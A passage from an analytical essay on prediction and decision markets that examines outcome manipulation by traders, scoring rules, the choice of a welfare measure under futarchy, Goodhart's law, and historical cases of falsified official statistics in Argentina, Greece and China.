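Nobody has therefore tested these markets without a human able to override them. Prices in Umbra's market were enough to reject the attempted theft, but an attacker who expects the team to cancel a successful theft has less reason to spend heavily on one. If MetaDAO removes the override, attackers may spend more than past proposals suggest.

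## Traders who can change the outcome

OldTek's finance director could win her own bet by having the company buy back its shares in the week of settlement. Proper scoring rules do not prevent this and may even reward a forecaster for changing the probability of the event she forecasts.

Suppose a company asks an engineer whether his project will finish on time and pays him by the quadratic score, with b set to $1,000. He believes the chance is 70%, so an honest report earns him $580 on average. If he secretly makes the project late, he can report a 0% chance and collect $1,000. He would earn the same by making sure it was on time, but that is usually harder.

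### When a delay pays

A market gives him the same temptation. Suppose that the project has a 20% chance of being late if he does his job and a 90% chance if he drags his feet. Dragging his feet has a private cost to him of c, which includes any lost bonus and the risk of being caught. If he owns n contracts that each pay $1 if the project is late, he gains from delaying it when

n × (0.9 − 0.2) > c

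If c is $700, he breaks even on stalling at 1,000 contracts. If he buys 1,500 at 20 cents each, he pays $300. When he does his job, the contracts are worth $300 on average, so he makes nothing. When he stalls, they are worth $1,350 on average, so he makes $350 after subtracting the purchase price and the private cost. His profit does not depend on how much the company loses from the delay.

An automated market maker would raise the price as he bought. If L is again the number of contracts needed to move the price by a dollar, buying from 20 to 90 cents gives him an expected profit of L × 0.7²/2, which exceeds $700 once L is above about 2,860. At that value of L, a sponsor who opens the market at 20 cents can lose at most about $915. So a subsidy of less than $1,000 could be enough to endanger a project worth millions.

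This conflicts with the main defence against price manipulation, which is to make the market more liquid. Deterring a studio owner with a $10,000 stake took a liquidity L of 16 million. By the same rough arithmetic, anyone who could secretly change a campaign's chance of success by five percentage points would expect to make $20,000 in that market.

A good salary can protect the project by raising c. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who repeatedly choose how hard to work and then trade on whether their project will succeed. If hard work brings them a reward or burden separate from the market, within a certain range, they work as hard as they would have without the market and forecast honestly. The market can distort their behaviour when working and slacking are equally attractive. But employees who would have slacked without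 the market still slack with it, and the model assumes that they feel the reward or burden of their effort immediately.

When traders disagree, some will push the project forward while others hold it back. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, show that a trader works for success exactly when she owns more contracts on success than on failure. Some of the traders' effort is wasted because they work against each other. In an example with two equally cautious traders, the optimist does more when the project looks likely to fail and the pessimist does more when it looks likely to succeed, so the market makes promising projects a little less likely to succeed.

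### Payments that never reward harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for payments that never give a forecaster a reason to harm whoever is paying. They call such payments "principal-aligned" and identify all the proper scoring rules that qualify.

Under Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score, an honest forecaster who thinks the chance of success is p expects a payment of p², so anything that makes success less likely also lowers her expected pay. If payments are scaled so that the maximum is $1,000, the engineer would expect $490 for an honest forecast of 70% and nothing if he made sure the project was late.

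The protection disappears in a market, where each trader receives her own score minus the previous trader's. If she lowers the forecast from 80% to 50%, she loses $210 if the project is on time and gains $390 if it is late. The company could avoid this by paying each forecaster her full score, but twenty forecasters could then cost it $20,000 instead of $1,000.

Shi and colleagues prove that overpayment like this is unavoidable. With n forecasters, any method that never rewards harmful acts must pay, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as a method without this protection. They find a similar result when the forecasters are unsure what the payer wants or can take only certain actions.

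### When the traders decide the result together

Sometimes the traders together determine the event they are betting on. Chakraborty and Das (2016), in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, based their model partly on experiments in which students bet on the ratings students would give their instructors. In the simplest version, Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of an instructor, and each votes up or down. A contract pays $1 if both vote up, 50 cents if they split and nothing if both vote down. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, but if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

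Suppose the market uses the quadratic score and opens at 50 cents. If Alice lowers the price to 25 cents, Bob can infer that she will vote down, because she now earns more from a low result. He can also vote down and move the price to zero, or vote up and move it back to 50 cents. Both moves earn him the same amount, and in equilibrium he votes down. If Alice had lowered the price below 25 cents, he would have earned more by voting up.

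Together they win the market maker's maximum possible loss, with 75% going to Alice and 25% to Bob. The final price is exactly right, but it gives little information about the instructor, because Bob's vote no longer depends on his opinion and Alice may not vote according to hers.

If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote instead, and her price can reveal what she knows. But this requires the chance that he trades to be very small. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that he likes the instructor, the two collude once the chance that he trades exceeds about 5%.

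The model's results are discouraging partly because two people control the whole outcome. Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives to manipulate the outcome where each person has little influence. They also sketch a version that adds voters who never trade, and there the price reflects some private information. Their results are therefore more worrying for a five-person project team than for a national election.

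### Secrets, causes and false records

A suspicious bet may come from a trader who knows a secret, causes the event, or corrupts the record that settles the bet, but public debate often treats all three as insider trading. A trader who knows a secret but can't affect the event usually makes the price more accurate. A trader who causes the event also makes the price accurate, but does so by changing the outcome. If a trader corrupts the record, the price may predict the record well but the event badly.

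The case over bets on Nicolás Maduro's fall is mainly about the alleged use of secret information. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Special Forces soldier, opened a Polymarket account on December 26, 2025, and bought contracts related to Maduro and Venezuela over the following week. US forces captured Maduro, then Venezuela's president, on January 3, 2026. Michigan Public (2026) puts the alleged bets at $32,000 and the winnings at more than $400,000.

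Prosecutors say Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the raid, so he may have had some influence over it as well as advance knowledge. But the charges concern classified information and the money he allegedly made from it, not altering the operation to win a bet. CBS News' *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in April 2026.

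On October 26, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the law on commodity trading covers trades on misappropriated information and that the details of a secret operation can be government property. Some of the charges depend on whether his contracts were "swaps", a category of financial contract, and she left that question for trial. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains the government's argument that they were swaps because holders of Venezuelan debt, for example, could have used them as insurance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, also brought a civil case, which is on hold until the criminal case ends.

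Polymarket says it flagged the trades and referred them to the government. It has since announced a partnership with Chainalysis, a blockchain data company, to monitor trading and trace it to individuals.

Macey and Enriques (2026) argue for little or no regulation of informed trading itself, because prediction markets benefit society mainly through the information in their prices. That argument is weaker when the information is dangerous to publish. The judge in Van Dyke's case cited reports that foreign adversaries routinely study these markets for clues about American plans, so a more accurate price could have warned Maduro. The argument also does not justify trading by people who cause an event or falsify its record.

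A bettor can also win by changing the record used to settle a bet, without changing the event itself. A reporter at *The Times of Israel* received threats over a story that settled a bet, and a bettor could win by frightening a reporter into rewriting such a story. In another incident, someone reportedly tampered with temperature readings, which could have the same effect, though the tampering is unproven.

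An exchange can also create this weakness itself. Chakraborty and Das point to Augur, a decentralised exchange where participants called reporters vote on what happened and can also bet on the same question. Reporters with enough votes could coordinate like Alice and Bob. A government that publishes the number used to settle bets has similar power on a much larger scale.

### Threats backed by bets

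In a decision market, a trader who can change the outcome can also influence the decision. Suppose OldTek's shares have a 60% chance of ending above $50 if the chief executive stays and a 55% chance if he goes. The operations director wants him gone. If the board keeps him, the director could quietly disrupt production and lower the 60% chance to 40%.

He sells 8,000 "keep" contracts at an average of 50 cents, which lowers the price from 60 to 40 cents. If the board keeps the chief executive, the director expects to lose $800 if he does his job and make $800 if he disrupts production, so the trade gives him a $1,600 incentive to disrupt it. Traders who know what he can do should believe the threat if the disruption costs him less than that, and they will leave the price at 40 cents.

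The board then dismisses the chief executive, and the exchange cancels the director's trades. He gets the dismissal he wanted, loses no money, and never has to carry out his threat. The prices were accurate, so other traders could not have made money by betting against them. The trading firm that threatens to harm a DAO's token uses the same method, but the director's bets make his threat more believable.

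He could also buy "dismiss" contracts and work harder only if the chief executive leaves. If this raises the chance of success enough, dismissal becomes the better choice, but only because he would not make the same effort if the chief executive stayed. Inverse-probability scoring does not help, because it corrects for a trader's influence on which action the company takes, not for what the trader does afterwards.

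### Position limits and required stakes

The simplest remedy is to limit how much anyone can bet. In the engineer's case, a limit of 1,000 contracts would remove his reason to delay the project. To set that limit, however, the company would have to know his private cost of delaying the project, and ten colleagues acting together could hold ten times as many contracts. Di and colleagues note that trading limits can also prevent people from revealing everything they know. Traders can easily evade limits when an exchange does not know who its customers are. Van Dyke allegedly traded under several usernames.

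For markets on managers' careers, Hanson proposed giving anyone who could sabotage the outcome a positive stake in success, which they could sell, but never letting them bet on failure. This rule fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's result that traders work against a project only when they own more contracts on failure than on success. The rule would also have stopped OldTek's operations director from selling "keep" contracts he did not own.

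The rule has to apply to each action separately. If the director owned 8,000 ordinary contracts that paid $1 on success whatever the board decided, he could also sell 8,000 "keep" contracts. His overall position would still look positive, but he would have nothing to lose from sabotage if the chief executive stayed.

A required stake also limits how much bad news a person can report. Suppose contracts on finishing on time trade at 80 cents in a market with an L of 3,000, and the engineer learns that the chance is only 10%. He has to sell 2,100 contracts to bring the price down to 10 cents. If the company has given him only 500, he can lower it to only about 63 cents. Giving him 2,100 would cost the company $1,680 at the opening price. Doing the same for fifty people who could each delay the project would cost $84,000, while the most the company could lose in the ordinary market is $960. The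 cost grows with the number of people, as in Shi and colleagues' theorem.

Once he has sold everything, he also has nothing left to lose from a delay. The company could make him keep 500 contracts. Raising the chance of a delay from 20% to 90% would then cost him $350, enough to outweigh a small bribe but not a chief executive's wish to keep his job. A secret bet on another exchange, or one placed by a friend, could cancel out the stake.

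A stake in success also doesn't stop someone from making a bad policy look good. OldTek's finance director already had a positive stake when she used company cash to raise the share price. Donald Trump made a similar distinction between betting for and against one's own side when reporters asked him about the Maduro bets. The Straits Times' *US soldier charged over making more than $511k on Maduro removal bets* reports that he compared Van Dyke to Pete Rose, a baseball player banned over gambling, and said it would have been "no good" if Rose had bet against his own team, but that Rose had bet on it. Yet a soldier who has bet on a raid happening by a certain date has a reason to favour going ahead when waiting would be wiser.

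Required stakes therefore work best when the company knows who could do damage, can see all their bets, and has a measure of success that is hard to fake. A small firm might meet these conditions for a handful of executives, but a government could hardly meet them for every official, contractor and foreign power able to make a policy fail.

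## The welfare measure as a target

Futarchy would depend on the welfare measure that settles its bets even if nobody could sabotage a policy or falsify a record. Traders make money by forecasting that measure, so the government will adopt whatever raises it, even if people lose more in ways the measure leaves out.

### What futarchy would maximise

Hanson calls his measure "GDP+". It starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. In the simplest version, the government takes the square root of each year's GDP and averages the results over the indefinite future, discounting later years by a few percent annually. A slightly more complex version divides the population into groups, for example by region, age or income, and adds the square roots of each group's GDP.

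The square root makes an extra dollar count for more in a poor group than in a rich one. Suppose a policy raises a rich group's output from 100 to 121 and lowers a poor group's from 25 to 16. Total output rises by 12, but the square roots add up to 15 both before and after, so the measure doesn't change.

Legislators could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, happiness and "cultural prowess" to the welfare measure, and subtract for violations of basic rights. They could also give weight to foreigners and animals. Hanson suspects the hardest choices will concern births and migration. He suggests a weight of 10% for any person anywhere and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants.

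The discount rate can determine whether a policy raises or lowers the welfare measure. At 3% a year, the first 20 years carry 45% of the total weight, and everything after the first century carries 5%. Suppose a policy raises annual welfare by one point for 20 years and then lowers it by one point forever. This policy lowers the measure at a discount rate of 3% but raises it at 5%.

Nobody can finish measuring welfare over an infinite future, so Hanson suggests averaging it over 20 years and adding a term for welfare as the government defines it at the end of that time. An even easier version combines this year's welfare with total welfare as the government will define it next year. Bets would settle sooner, but their value would depend on what future legislators decide to count as welfare.

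One critic, Suri, doubted that markets could forecast a policy's effects fifteen years ahead. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies that anyone who judges policies by their long-term consequences has to estimate those consequences somehow. This is a fair defence of using markets, but it doesn't show that market estimates are good enough to bind a government.

A share or token price avoids most of these difficulties. It is available every day, no office has to compute it, and it reflects profits that investors expect decades from now. But it measures only what owners receive, which is why Ranger's token holders could gain from closing a business with good prospects.

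Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* describes a national equivalent. The government would let people buy and sell citizenships, and the welfare measure would be the total market value of all citizenships plus that of the nation's real estate and other assets. The nation would act like an apartment complex, maximising the rent it can charge minus its expenses.

Hanson's *What Do Humans Want?* lists property values among the "pretty safe options" for cities. A reader points out that high property values make housing more expensive. Suppose a city has 100,000 homes worth $300,000 each, and building 20,000 more would lower the price to $240,000. The total value of its housing would fall from $30 billion to $28.8 billion, so a city that maximised property values would reject the new homes, which could house 20,000 more families.

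### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A measure can fail this way because it omits something people value, because its link to welfare breaks in unusual conditions, or because someone finds a way to raise the number directly.

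The simplest problem with a welfare measure is that it can omit things people value. The blog post *what a futarchy should maximize* (2005) calls the choice of measure the weakest part of the argument for futarchy. For example, a government that maximised GDP might prefer Microsoft's commercial software to free alternatives because free software has no sales to count. The post proposes maximising life expectancy instead. That measure is easier to agree on, but it omits even more, since a policy that doubled everyone's free time would not raise it unless people also lived longer.

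Hanson has argued that output indirectly captures much of what it seems to omit. In an email exchange about gross world product, he wrote that pain and death should lower it. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: Voting and Idea Futures*, replied that he saw no obvious link between output and pain, and that output's correlation with the value people place on avoiding death was probably much closer to zero than to one. A retired person's death, for example, may hardly affect output.

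A measure that works well in familiar conditions can also fail in others. Hanson points out that people in Sweden are clearly more satisfied on average than people in Ethiopia, and that GDP reflects this. But a measure that distinguishes rich countries from poor ones may be a poor guide to whether a rich country should lengthen its working week.

Traders have no reason to price in the risk that a policy destroys everything, because nobody could collect on a bet afterwards. Suppose a policy raises welfare by 2% if civilisation survives but adds a 5% chance that it doesn't. Traders will price in the 2% gain, although expected welfare falls by about 3%. Hanson suggests adding official estimates of the risks a country has run so far to the welfare measure, including disasters it avoided by luck. Those estimates would be much harder to check than GDP.

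People can also raise the welfare measure without doing anything useful. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of nails it produced, so it made a few enormous ones. If the measure were GDP, two parents could raise it by $40,000 a year by each paying the other $20,000 to look after their children, with no more childcare than before.

### Honest markets that choose the worse policy

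Suppose a country's index adds the yearly value per person of paid output and health, and is now $40,000. The index leaves out free time and unpaid care. The government can adopt paid parental leave (policy A) or let employers require weekend shifts (policy B).

| Yearly effect per person | A: parental leave | B: weekend shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid output | +$200 | +$600 |
| Health | +$100 | −$50 |
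| Free time and unpaid care | +$400 | −$350 |
| Measured index | +$300 | +$550 |
| True welfare | +$700 | +$200 |

If contracts pay $1 for every $1,000 in the index, honest traders will price them at $40.30 under policy A and $40.55 under policy B. The government will choose B, although A does more than three times as much good. A trader who knows that A does more good can't profit from that knowledge. If she bids A up to $40.60 and the government adopts it, she loses 30 cents on every contract she bought at that price.

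Better payment rules won't help either. Inverse-probability scoring rewards traders for forecasting the index accurately, and these forecasts are already accurate. If the free time people lose to weekend shifts were worth $600 instead of $350, policy B would lower true welfare by $50, and the market would still choose it.

Hanson concedes that futarchy would magnify measurement errors, because traders would favour policies that widen the gap between measured and real welfare. Random errors in the statistics matter less, because traders can't predict which policies they will favour. Suppose that true effects and predictable errors are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution around zero. On average, the real part of a proposal's measured gain is then

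σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

Here σ_V is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ_E is that of the predictable errors. If the two are equal, half of the measured gain is real. If σ_E is half of σ_V, 80% is real. On these assumptions, proposals that raise the index still do good on average. But the calculation assumes the errors are accidental, and people who profit from an approval have a reason to look for proposals with large errors.

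### Paying for the part that can be measured

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that explains why rewarding measured results can make unmeasured ones worse. A worker divides her effort between several tasks, and her employer can measure the results of only some of them. The more she does of one task, the more tiring she finds the others.

For example, a teacher puts effort x into preparing students for tests and y into making them curious. Her effort costs her

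½x² + ½y² + ½xy

She also gets 6 units of satisfaction from each unit of either kind of work. On a flat salary, she chooses x = 4 and y = 4. If the school then pays a bonus worth 3 for each unit of test preparation, she chooses x = 8 and y = 2. She values curiosity as much as before, but the extra test preparation leaves her with less energy for it.

If a unit of curiosity is worth three times as much to the students as a unit of test preparation, the total value of the teacher's work falls from 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 to 8 + 3 × 2 = 14, even though her measured results have doubled. The school would do better to pay a flat salary, which is often the best choice in the model when an important task is hard to measure.

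Hanson replies to this objection that traders, unlike teachers, are roughly risk-neutral and that their estimates involve no relevant hidden effort. He therefore sees no reason to leave an important value out of the index just because the best available measure is noisy. For example, if people care about beautiful city centres, many independent commissions could rank the centres by beauty, and a city's index could include its median ranking.

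Noise alone is a poor reason to leave something out of the welfare index. But under futarchy, the choice of what to include affects the incentives of the officials, companies and campaigners who design policies. Under Hanson's conservative rules, a successful proposer would receive $1 million, based only on how the market expects the policy to affect the index. She therefore has little reason to work on a policy whose benefits the index omits.

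### Three ways to use the gap

The employers who want weekend shifts can start by lobbying to keep free time out of the index. This is a dispute about values, so no trader can make money by correcting them. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson predicts that public debate will focus less on facts and more on which outcomes people want.

Lobbyists would have plenty of room to argue about what the welfare measure should reward. Hanson polled people on 16 possible goals, and five very different ones (liberty, happiness, health, meaning and vitality) had an average priority of at least 70% of the top score. His respondents were mostly his own followers, so the ranking means little, but other groups may be just as unsure which goals matter most. He also suggests that a government could appease groups strong enough to overthrow it by giving more weight to outcomes they favour.

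At the extreme, legislators could write a policy into the welfare measure by adding a large bonus that applies only if the government builds a particular road. Hanson would let courts strike down such terms. A bonus for "access to transport" would be harder for them to reject, even if only one planned road would earn it.

The employers can also propose policy B and leave the trading to others. Weekend shifts do raise the index, so traders with no stake in the decision will bid up policy B's price, expecting to profit. Earlier manipulators, such as the studio owner, had to make a price inaccurate and hope that nobody corrected it.

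Influencing the office that computes the index is riskier. Hanson argues that this would bias a decision only if traders expected someone to change the figures after one choice and not the other. He thinks this is unlikely because that person would need a lot of money to bet, or would have to convince traders without alerting the authorities.

But a politician's ordinary interests can create the same expectation. Suppose a minister's career depends on a new policy that would lower the index by $100. Traders expect that if it passes, he will pressure the statistics office into adding $150 to the published figure. They price contracts at $40.05 if the policy passes and $40.00 if it doesn't, so the government adopts it. The minister hasn't bet or announced a plan, and each trader has forecast the published figure correctly.

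### Amending the definition

Voters can respond to a bad decision by changing the index. Hanson imagines legislators starting with GDP and comparing amendments by the choices they would lead to. Supporters of counting free time could point to parental leave and weekend shifts as a case that the current definition gets wrong. Opponents would look for cases where the amendment would lead to worse choices. Once the amendment passed, someone could propose repealing policy B under the new definition.

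This works best for harm that the government can undo. Amendments also complicate the betting, because each contract pays according to the definition in force when its market opened. If legislators amended the index every year and contracts ran for 20 years, statisticians would have to maintain about 20 versions at once. *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* gives this as a reason to limit how often the definition changes, although infrequent changes leave more time to exploit a gap.

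The same post describes ways to set the index that are harder for lobbyists to influence. One is to show random citizens two random combinations of measured quantities, ask which they prefer, and fit a formula to their answers. Lobbyists wouldn't know which citizens to approach. But the citizens could compare only quantities that someone had already decided to measure, and the post doesn't address that decision. A quantity that was left out, such as free time, would stay out of the index no matter how many citizens were asked.

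Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, proposed asking each citizen once a year to rate how well their life has gone, from 0 to 1. This could capture anything people notice about their own lives, including lost free time, but people could answer strategically. If 1% of citizens report 1 instead of an honest 0.6 whenever the government adopts their favourite policy, the average rises by 0.004. Their policy could then beat one that improves everyone's life by 0.003.

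### Measuring a few cases carefully

Measuring every policy carefully would be expensive, but measuring a random sample may be enough. Abramowicz (2021) describes a similar scheme for people who lose disproportionately from new legislation. They could sell their claims for compensation to intermediaries. A tribunal would carefully assess about 1,000 claims out of millions, and the intermediaries holding those claims would share the entire compensation fund in proportion to the tribunal's valuations. Intermediaries would therefore have a reason to pay more for stronger claims, even though the tribunal would not examine most claims.

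A government could apply this to its policies. If a careful study costs $5 million, studying 1,000 policies would cost $5 billion, while studying a random 1% of them would cost $50 million. Bets would stand only for policies in the sample, with stakes 100 times as large. If the studies counted free time, policy A would trade above policy B, even though almost all policies would never be studied. The government would draw the sample after making its decisions, so it wouldn't have to take any actions at random.

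This reduces the cost of measurement but doesn't determine what to measure. The researchers would count free time only if someone told them to, and they would have to separate a policy's effects from those of everything else that happened. The larger stakes would also make them worth bribing. The government could protect them somewhat by choosing them at random and at the last moment. Traders would also have to make large deposits, as they always do when settlement is rare.

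Hanson credits McCluskey with a related way to choose the definition of welfare. Legislators would select a range of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and private groups would then propose formulas. Juries or the legislature would judge a random subset of the choices, and the market would pick the formula that traders expected to agree with those verdicts most often. A lobbyist would have to influence the verdicts without knowing which cases would come up. The method still depends on descriptions of the outcomes that are detailed enough to reveal what a formula leaves out.

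### Vetoes and several measures

Hanson's veto, which is based on next year's definition of welfare, could stop a policy before it exploits a gap in the current one. Someone who spots such a gap could bet that legislators will soon close it.

The veto turns out to be weak in the weekend example. Take the version in which policy B raises the current index by $550 but lowers true welfare by $50, and suppose that the only likely amendment is to count free time. If a policy gains G under the old definition and loses H under the new one, the expected effect is negative only when the probability of the amendment is greater than

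G / (G + H)

With these figures, traders would have to be more than 92% sure that legislators would act within a year. If the policy lowered true welfare by $1,100, they would need to be more than 33% sure. The veto is therefore better at stopping disastrous policies than slightly harmful ones that raise the index a lot. Hanson also notes that the veto would give more power to legislators with private knowledge of upcoming amendments.

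Hanson would also forbid markets to approve policies that substantially change how the government defines or measures welfare, and courts would enforce the ban. This would block a bill to rewrite the GDP formula, but a subsidy that encouraged parents to pay each other for childcare would inflate GDP without changing the formula. Judges would have to decide whether the subsidy mainly affected welfare or the statistics, which is close to deciding whether it is a good policy.

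Using several agencies makes the figures harder to falsify. If five agencies measure welfare separately and the official figure is the median, someone has to influence three of them to control it. But if all five get their data or funding from the same ministry, the minister may be able to influence them all at once. All five would also miss anything that the definition of welfare leaves out.

The government could instead keep separate indexes for output, health and free time, and reject any policy that lowers one of them. This would stop the weekend shifts, but it would also give a veto to every group with an index to protect. If a good policy has an independent 10% chance of lowering each of ten indexes, it has only a 35% chance of passing.

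### Whether existing governments do better

Governments already pursue poor measures, and Hanson argues that any use of crude welfare statistics in policy carries the same risk. Economists often recommend a policy because a statistical study suggests it raises GDP. Hanson thinks anyone who accepts such advice should accept the same advice from a market. He adds that much already depends on GDP, and that most rich countries seem to have kept corruption in its long-term measurement tolerable.

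This is a good reply to anyone who trusts GDP studies but rejects GDP markets. It is a weaker defence of futarchy's binding rule. A minister who reads a study finding that weekend shifts would raise GDP can still reject them because people would see less of their families. Under futarchy, she would have to get the definition of welfare changed first. But she could also misuse that discretion to protect a friend's business or a popular but mistaken policy.

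The comparison therefore depends on how the government would use the freedom that futarchy takes away. If it usually ignores good evidence, a crude index may still lead to better policies, especially in a poor country where higher output would improve almost everything people care about. In a rich country, more of the remaining choices involve things that GDP omits. Its government could get much of the benefit of futarchy by running separate advisory markets on income, health and free time, and letting elected representatives weigh the forecasts. Before any decision was made, voters would then see that weekend shifts were expected to raise output by $600 and take away free time worth $350 to them.

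## Official statistics that were falsified or put under pressure

Governments have sometimes falsified the kind of statistic that would settle bets under futarchy. In the best-documented case, Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index (CPI), the usual measure of inflation, in January 2007 and published figures that were far too low until 2015.

### Argentina's price index

In 2006, Argentina's annual inflation rose above 12%, and subsidies and price controls failed to stop it. The price index came from INDEC, the national statistics institute, which kept the names of the shops it surveyed secret. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo 2021), the government tried to identify those shops before it took over INDEC. Anyone with the list could hold down the index by pressuring only those shops.

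The government then dismissed the people who calculated the CPI. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of it, said that Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, had wanted her to drop the decimals from the monthly figures instead of rounding them. *Argentina's inflation problem* points out that this can greatly change the annual rate, since inflation of 1.9% a month compounds to 25.3% a year, while 1% a month compounds to 12.7%. Ana María Edwin, who later ran INDEC, accused Bevacqua's office of overstating inflation, perhaps to benefit holders of bonds linked to the index.

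Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, tested the official figures with software that recorded every price on supermarket websites each day from October 2007 to March 2011. He did the same in four other Latin American countries to check whether one supermarket's website could stand in for an official survey.

| Country | Average annual inflation online | Official figure for similar goods |
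|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Brazil and Colombia matched well too. In Argentina, the gap remained when Cavallo switched to a second supermarket with richer customers, and when he counted only goods under price controls. He also rebuilt the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. Its price rose by 91% online and 31% in the official figures. When striking farmers blocked the roads in March 2008, the online price of the basket jumped, but the official price hardly moved.

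The official series rose and fell at the same times as the online one, but by much less. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official figures by taking a third of the online inflation rate. He therefore suspects that a few officials altered the total at the end of the process, which would have been easier than changing thousands of individual prices.

### The contracts that depended on it

Argentina had issued bonds whose value rose with the CPI. Over the period Cavallo studied, 100 pesos linked to the official supermarket index would have grown to 135, compared with more than 200 if linked to the online index. Bondholders therefore received roughly a third less than accurate figures would have given them. Morelli and Moretti (2022) describe this as effectively a partial default. They find that investors also began to demand higher returns on Argentina's dollar bonds, whose payments did not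 depend on inflation.

Argentina also had securities that gave it a reason not to understate inflation. In its 2005 debt restructuring, it issued warrants that paid holders when official economic growth exceeded a threshold of about 3%. Statisticians calculate real growth by subtracting inflation from growth in money terms, so understating inflation makes growth look higher and the warrants more expensive for the government. Official growth in the year to March 2011 was about 10%, but Cavallo estimates that it would have been only 0.5% with his price index.

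In 2014, INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, changed the base year for GDP and reported growth of 3.0% for 2013, just too low to trigger a payment on the country's GDP-linked securities. Holders of the securities sued, and in 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The ruling depended on how the contract dealt with a change of base year.

Cavallo doubts that the government falsified the CPI mainly to save money on bonds, because the savings were tiny compared with the damage. He thinks officials more likely wanted to hide what they expected to be a brief rise in inflation, and then found it harder each year to admit what they had done. If he is right, limits on betting would not have prevented the fraud.

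A decision market with the goal of low inflation might have picked the right policy despite this fraud. Suppose prices would rise by 24% under one policy and 18% under another, and INDEC always reported a third of the true rate. Traders would expect official figures of 8% and 6%, so the market would still favor the policy with lower inflation, though by a smaller margin.

The result is worse if the goal is real growth. Suppose policy A raises output by 1% without raising prices, while policy B raises prices by 9% and adds nothing to output. If statisticians subtract only 3% for inflation, policy B appears to raise output by almost 6%, and honest traders will favour it. Argentina's GDP figures were probably less distorted than this because, according to Cavallo, statisticians adjusted them using a measure of inflation that was well above the CPI, although still below inflation in online prices.

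### Fines and censure

One consultant told GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* that before 2007 nobody in Argentina paid for private inflation figures while everyone trusted the official ones. Once that trust collapsed, consultancies and provincial governments published their own estimates, and the public's inflation expectations, as measured by surveys, reached 30% by the end of 2007.

In February 2011, the Argentine government sent economists letters that imposed fines and threatened prison if they continued to publish their own inflation estimates. The Center for Global Development's *G-20 Member Argentina Is Failing Basic Data Transparency Test on Inflation* (2011) puts the fines at $100,000. In one letter, the government objected that an economist had counted the cost of domestic servants, which it called "a wage, not a price". Most of the economists gave in, and seven provinces announced that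 they would stop publishing. The government could not stop Cavallo's software because it collected prices from abroad. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, published an average of the private estimates.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to provide accurate data, but it acted slowly against Argentina. According to IMF *Press Release No. 16/497* (2016), its board found Argentina in breach in July 2011, issued a statement of concern in September 2012, and issued a declaration of censure in February 2013. The Bangkok Post called the censure unprecedented and said it could eventually have led to Argentina losing its vote or its membership. The IMF instead agreed a timetable for new statistics and lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

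The criminal case took longer still. In 2024, a court gave Moreno a suspended three-year sentence and banned him from public office for six years, the Buenos Aires Times reported. An appeal court upheld the conviction in May 2025, after which only the Supreme Court could review it, according to Cholila Online (2025).

Argentina's price index was in dispute again in early 2026, though nobody claimed that officials had invented prices. INDEC had scheduled a new method for February 10. Eight days earlier, its director resigned, and the economy minister postponed the change until inflation had come down. The American Statistical Association called this interference in its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). Economists told Fortune (2026) that the old method understated inflation. A government that can choose when to adopt a better method can influence the figure without falsifying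 anything, and a court would find it hard to treat that as fraud.

### Greece's deficit

European Union rules tell governments to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, which gave Greek governments a reason to report low ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had already found one method of doing this. The state's accounts for 2003 and 2004 left out payments from the state budget to DEKA, a state holding company, while DEKA's accounts recorded the money as income. Eurostat explained that such a transfer should cancel out, so if €100 million appears only as income, the deficit looks €100 million smaller.

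In October 2009, Greece's newly elected government raised its forecast of that year's deficit from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP. The European Commission investigated and found "deliberate misreporting" by the Greek authorities (krissonseu, *EU report slams Greece over false statistics*, 2010). It also found that political pressure had obstructed the collection of accurate figures (European Sources Online, *Greece condemned for falsifying data*, 2010). In November 2010, Eurostat published a figure of 15.4%, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6%, MNI reported. A bet on the 2009 deficit would therefore have paid different amounts depending on which of these figures was used to settle it.

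Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over Greece's new independent statistics authority in 2010 and corrected the country's deficit figures. Eurostat accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit and so helping to justify austerity. The courts eventually cleared him of that, but they also gave him a suspended two-year sentence for publishing the figures without his board's approval. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the trial on this second charge had been unfair. His case is a reason to doubt that an independent office can protect a welfare measure, since future heads of such an office can see that they might be prosecuted for publishing honest figures.

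### Growth targets and night-time lights

Chinese local officials have long depended on economic growth for promotion, and for years they also supplied the growth figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then ran Liaoning province and later became prime minister, told an American diplomat that GDP figures were "for reference only". According to an article that volewica (2023) reposted, he preferred indicators such as electricity use.

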